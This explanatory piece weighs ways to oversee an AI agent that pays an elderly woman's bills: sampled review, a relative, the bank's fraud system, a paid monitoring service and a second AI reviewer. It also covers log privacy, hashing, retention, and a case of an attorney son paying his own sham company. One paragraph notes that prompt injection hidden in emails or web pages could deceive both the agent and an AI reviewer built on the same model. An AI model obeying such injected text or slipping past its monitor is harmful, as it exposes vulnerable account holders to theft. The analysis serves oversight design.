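If the AI agent makes 100 entries a day as it reads bills, compares tariffs and checks payments, it will make 3,000 a month. Reading them at five seconds each would take somebody more than four hours, and Margaret can't follow them at all.

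A reviewer who reads only a random sample can easily miss fraud. If three of the 3,000 entries are fraudulent and the reviewer reads 50 at random, the chance of finding at least one is about 5%. The reviewer would find much more by checking every payment to a new account, every refusal and every change to a permission, which together might come to ten entries a month.

David would understand those ten entries best because he knows that his mother's boiler failed in January and that the plumber is genuine. But he set up the AI agent, so he would be checking his own instructions. Adult children are also the most common thieves in FinCEN's reports of theft by trusted people. His sister would be a better reviewer if she has time and isn't afraid of a family row.

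The bank's fraud system checks every payment as it happens and can stop one before the money leaves. It can also compare Margaret's account with millions of others and may identify a fraudster's account from an earlier case. But it has no access to what she or David told the AI agent, and a theft of £20 a week looks like ordinary spending. The bank may have to refund her if it concludes that a payment was fraudulent, which gives it a reason not to investigate thoroughly.

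An independent service would have no inheritance to protect or refund to avoid. The OPG provides some of this oversight for attorneys and deputies. A private company could do the same for AI agents, but at £10 a month it would cost Margaret £120 a year, 1% of her savings, to monitor an agent that may save her less than that on electricity. The company would also need permission to pause payments, because otherwise it could only tell her about a problem she might not understand.

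Another AI model could read all 3,000 entries in minutes and compare each with her permission. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests that an automatic check can catch far more than a tired person. But the log contains text from emails and web pages, so a prompt injection that deceived the first AI might also deceive its reviewer, particularly if both use the same model. A reviewer that wrongly flagged 1% of entries would send the family 30 false alarms a month. It also couldn't check in person whether a gardener had cut the grass.

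The most sensible arrangement combines some of these, so that each makes up for some of what the others miss. An AI model from a different company could read the whole log and pick out a few entries, David's sister could review them each month, and the bank could pause a payment at her request. This depends on the sister, though, and many account holders have nobody like her. A charity or public body would have to review the entries for them, and the OPG's backlog suggests that it would need a lot more staff first.

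### What the log reveals about Margaret

A complete log is more intrusive than a bank statement. Besides Margaret's payment to a clinic, it would show that the AI agent opened the clinic's letter, what she asked about it, and that she asked the same question four times that night. A thief who stole the log would learn whom she trusts, what confuses her and which payments the bank refused.

Different reviewers need different parts of the log. David's sister could see payments, refusals and changes to permissions, but not the letters or Margaret's questions. The bank needs to see the permission and the payment request, but has no reason to know which tariffs the AI agent looked at. Margaret should also be able to see who has read her log, as patients have asked to do with their medical records.

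Hashes protect privacy only partly. Under Nelson's scheme, the shared log holds a hash of the receipt instead of its contents, so an outsider can't read Margaret's limits there. But the entry also includes a code derived from her key, which an observer could use to see how often she authorises something. If a system hashed only a short, predictable text such as "gas £92", an outsider could also discover the amount by hashing every likely one until a hash matched. Adding a long random number to the text before hashing prevents that.

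A log that nobody can change also conflicts with Margaret's interest in having old information deleted. The company could keep her letters outside the log, store only their hashes in it, and later delete the letters. But it would then have no copy of a forged bill if she discovered the fraud after a year. Thefts by relatives in the American study lasted an average of 197 days, so a company that deleted everything after three months would often destroy the evidence of how they began. Records of payments and permissions are worth keeping for several years. The company could delete her late-night questions within days, unless somebody has already raised a concern.

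### David pays his own company

Suppose Margaret has lost the capacity to manage her money, and her son David, acting as her attorney, tells the AI agent to pay £60 a week to "Riverside Garden Care", a company he owns that does no gardening. The log is complete and records that David authorised the payments as her attorney, that the agent stayed within its permission, and that every signature was genuine. An AI reviewer finds that the payments match David's instructions, and the bank sees a small regular bill.

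David's sister notices the new name on her monthly list and remembers that the garden is mostly paving. A free search of the public company register shows that David is the company's director. Even if he does the work himself, an attorney can normally claim only expenses, not payment for his time, unless the power of attorney allows it.

She reports him to the OPG, which can investigate because their mother lacks capacity. At the 2025–26 average of 198 working days, the investigation would take about 40 weeks. If the payments continued until then, Margaret would lose another £2,400, and the OPG couldn't recover the money for her. The bank should therefore keep paying for the gas but let the sister pause payments to that one company while the OPG investigates.
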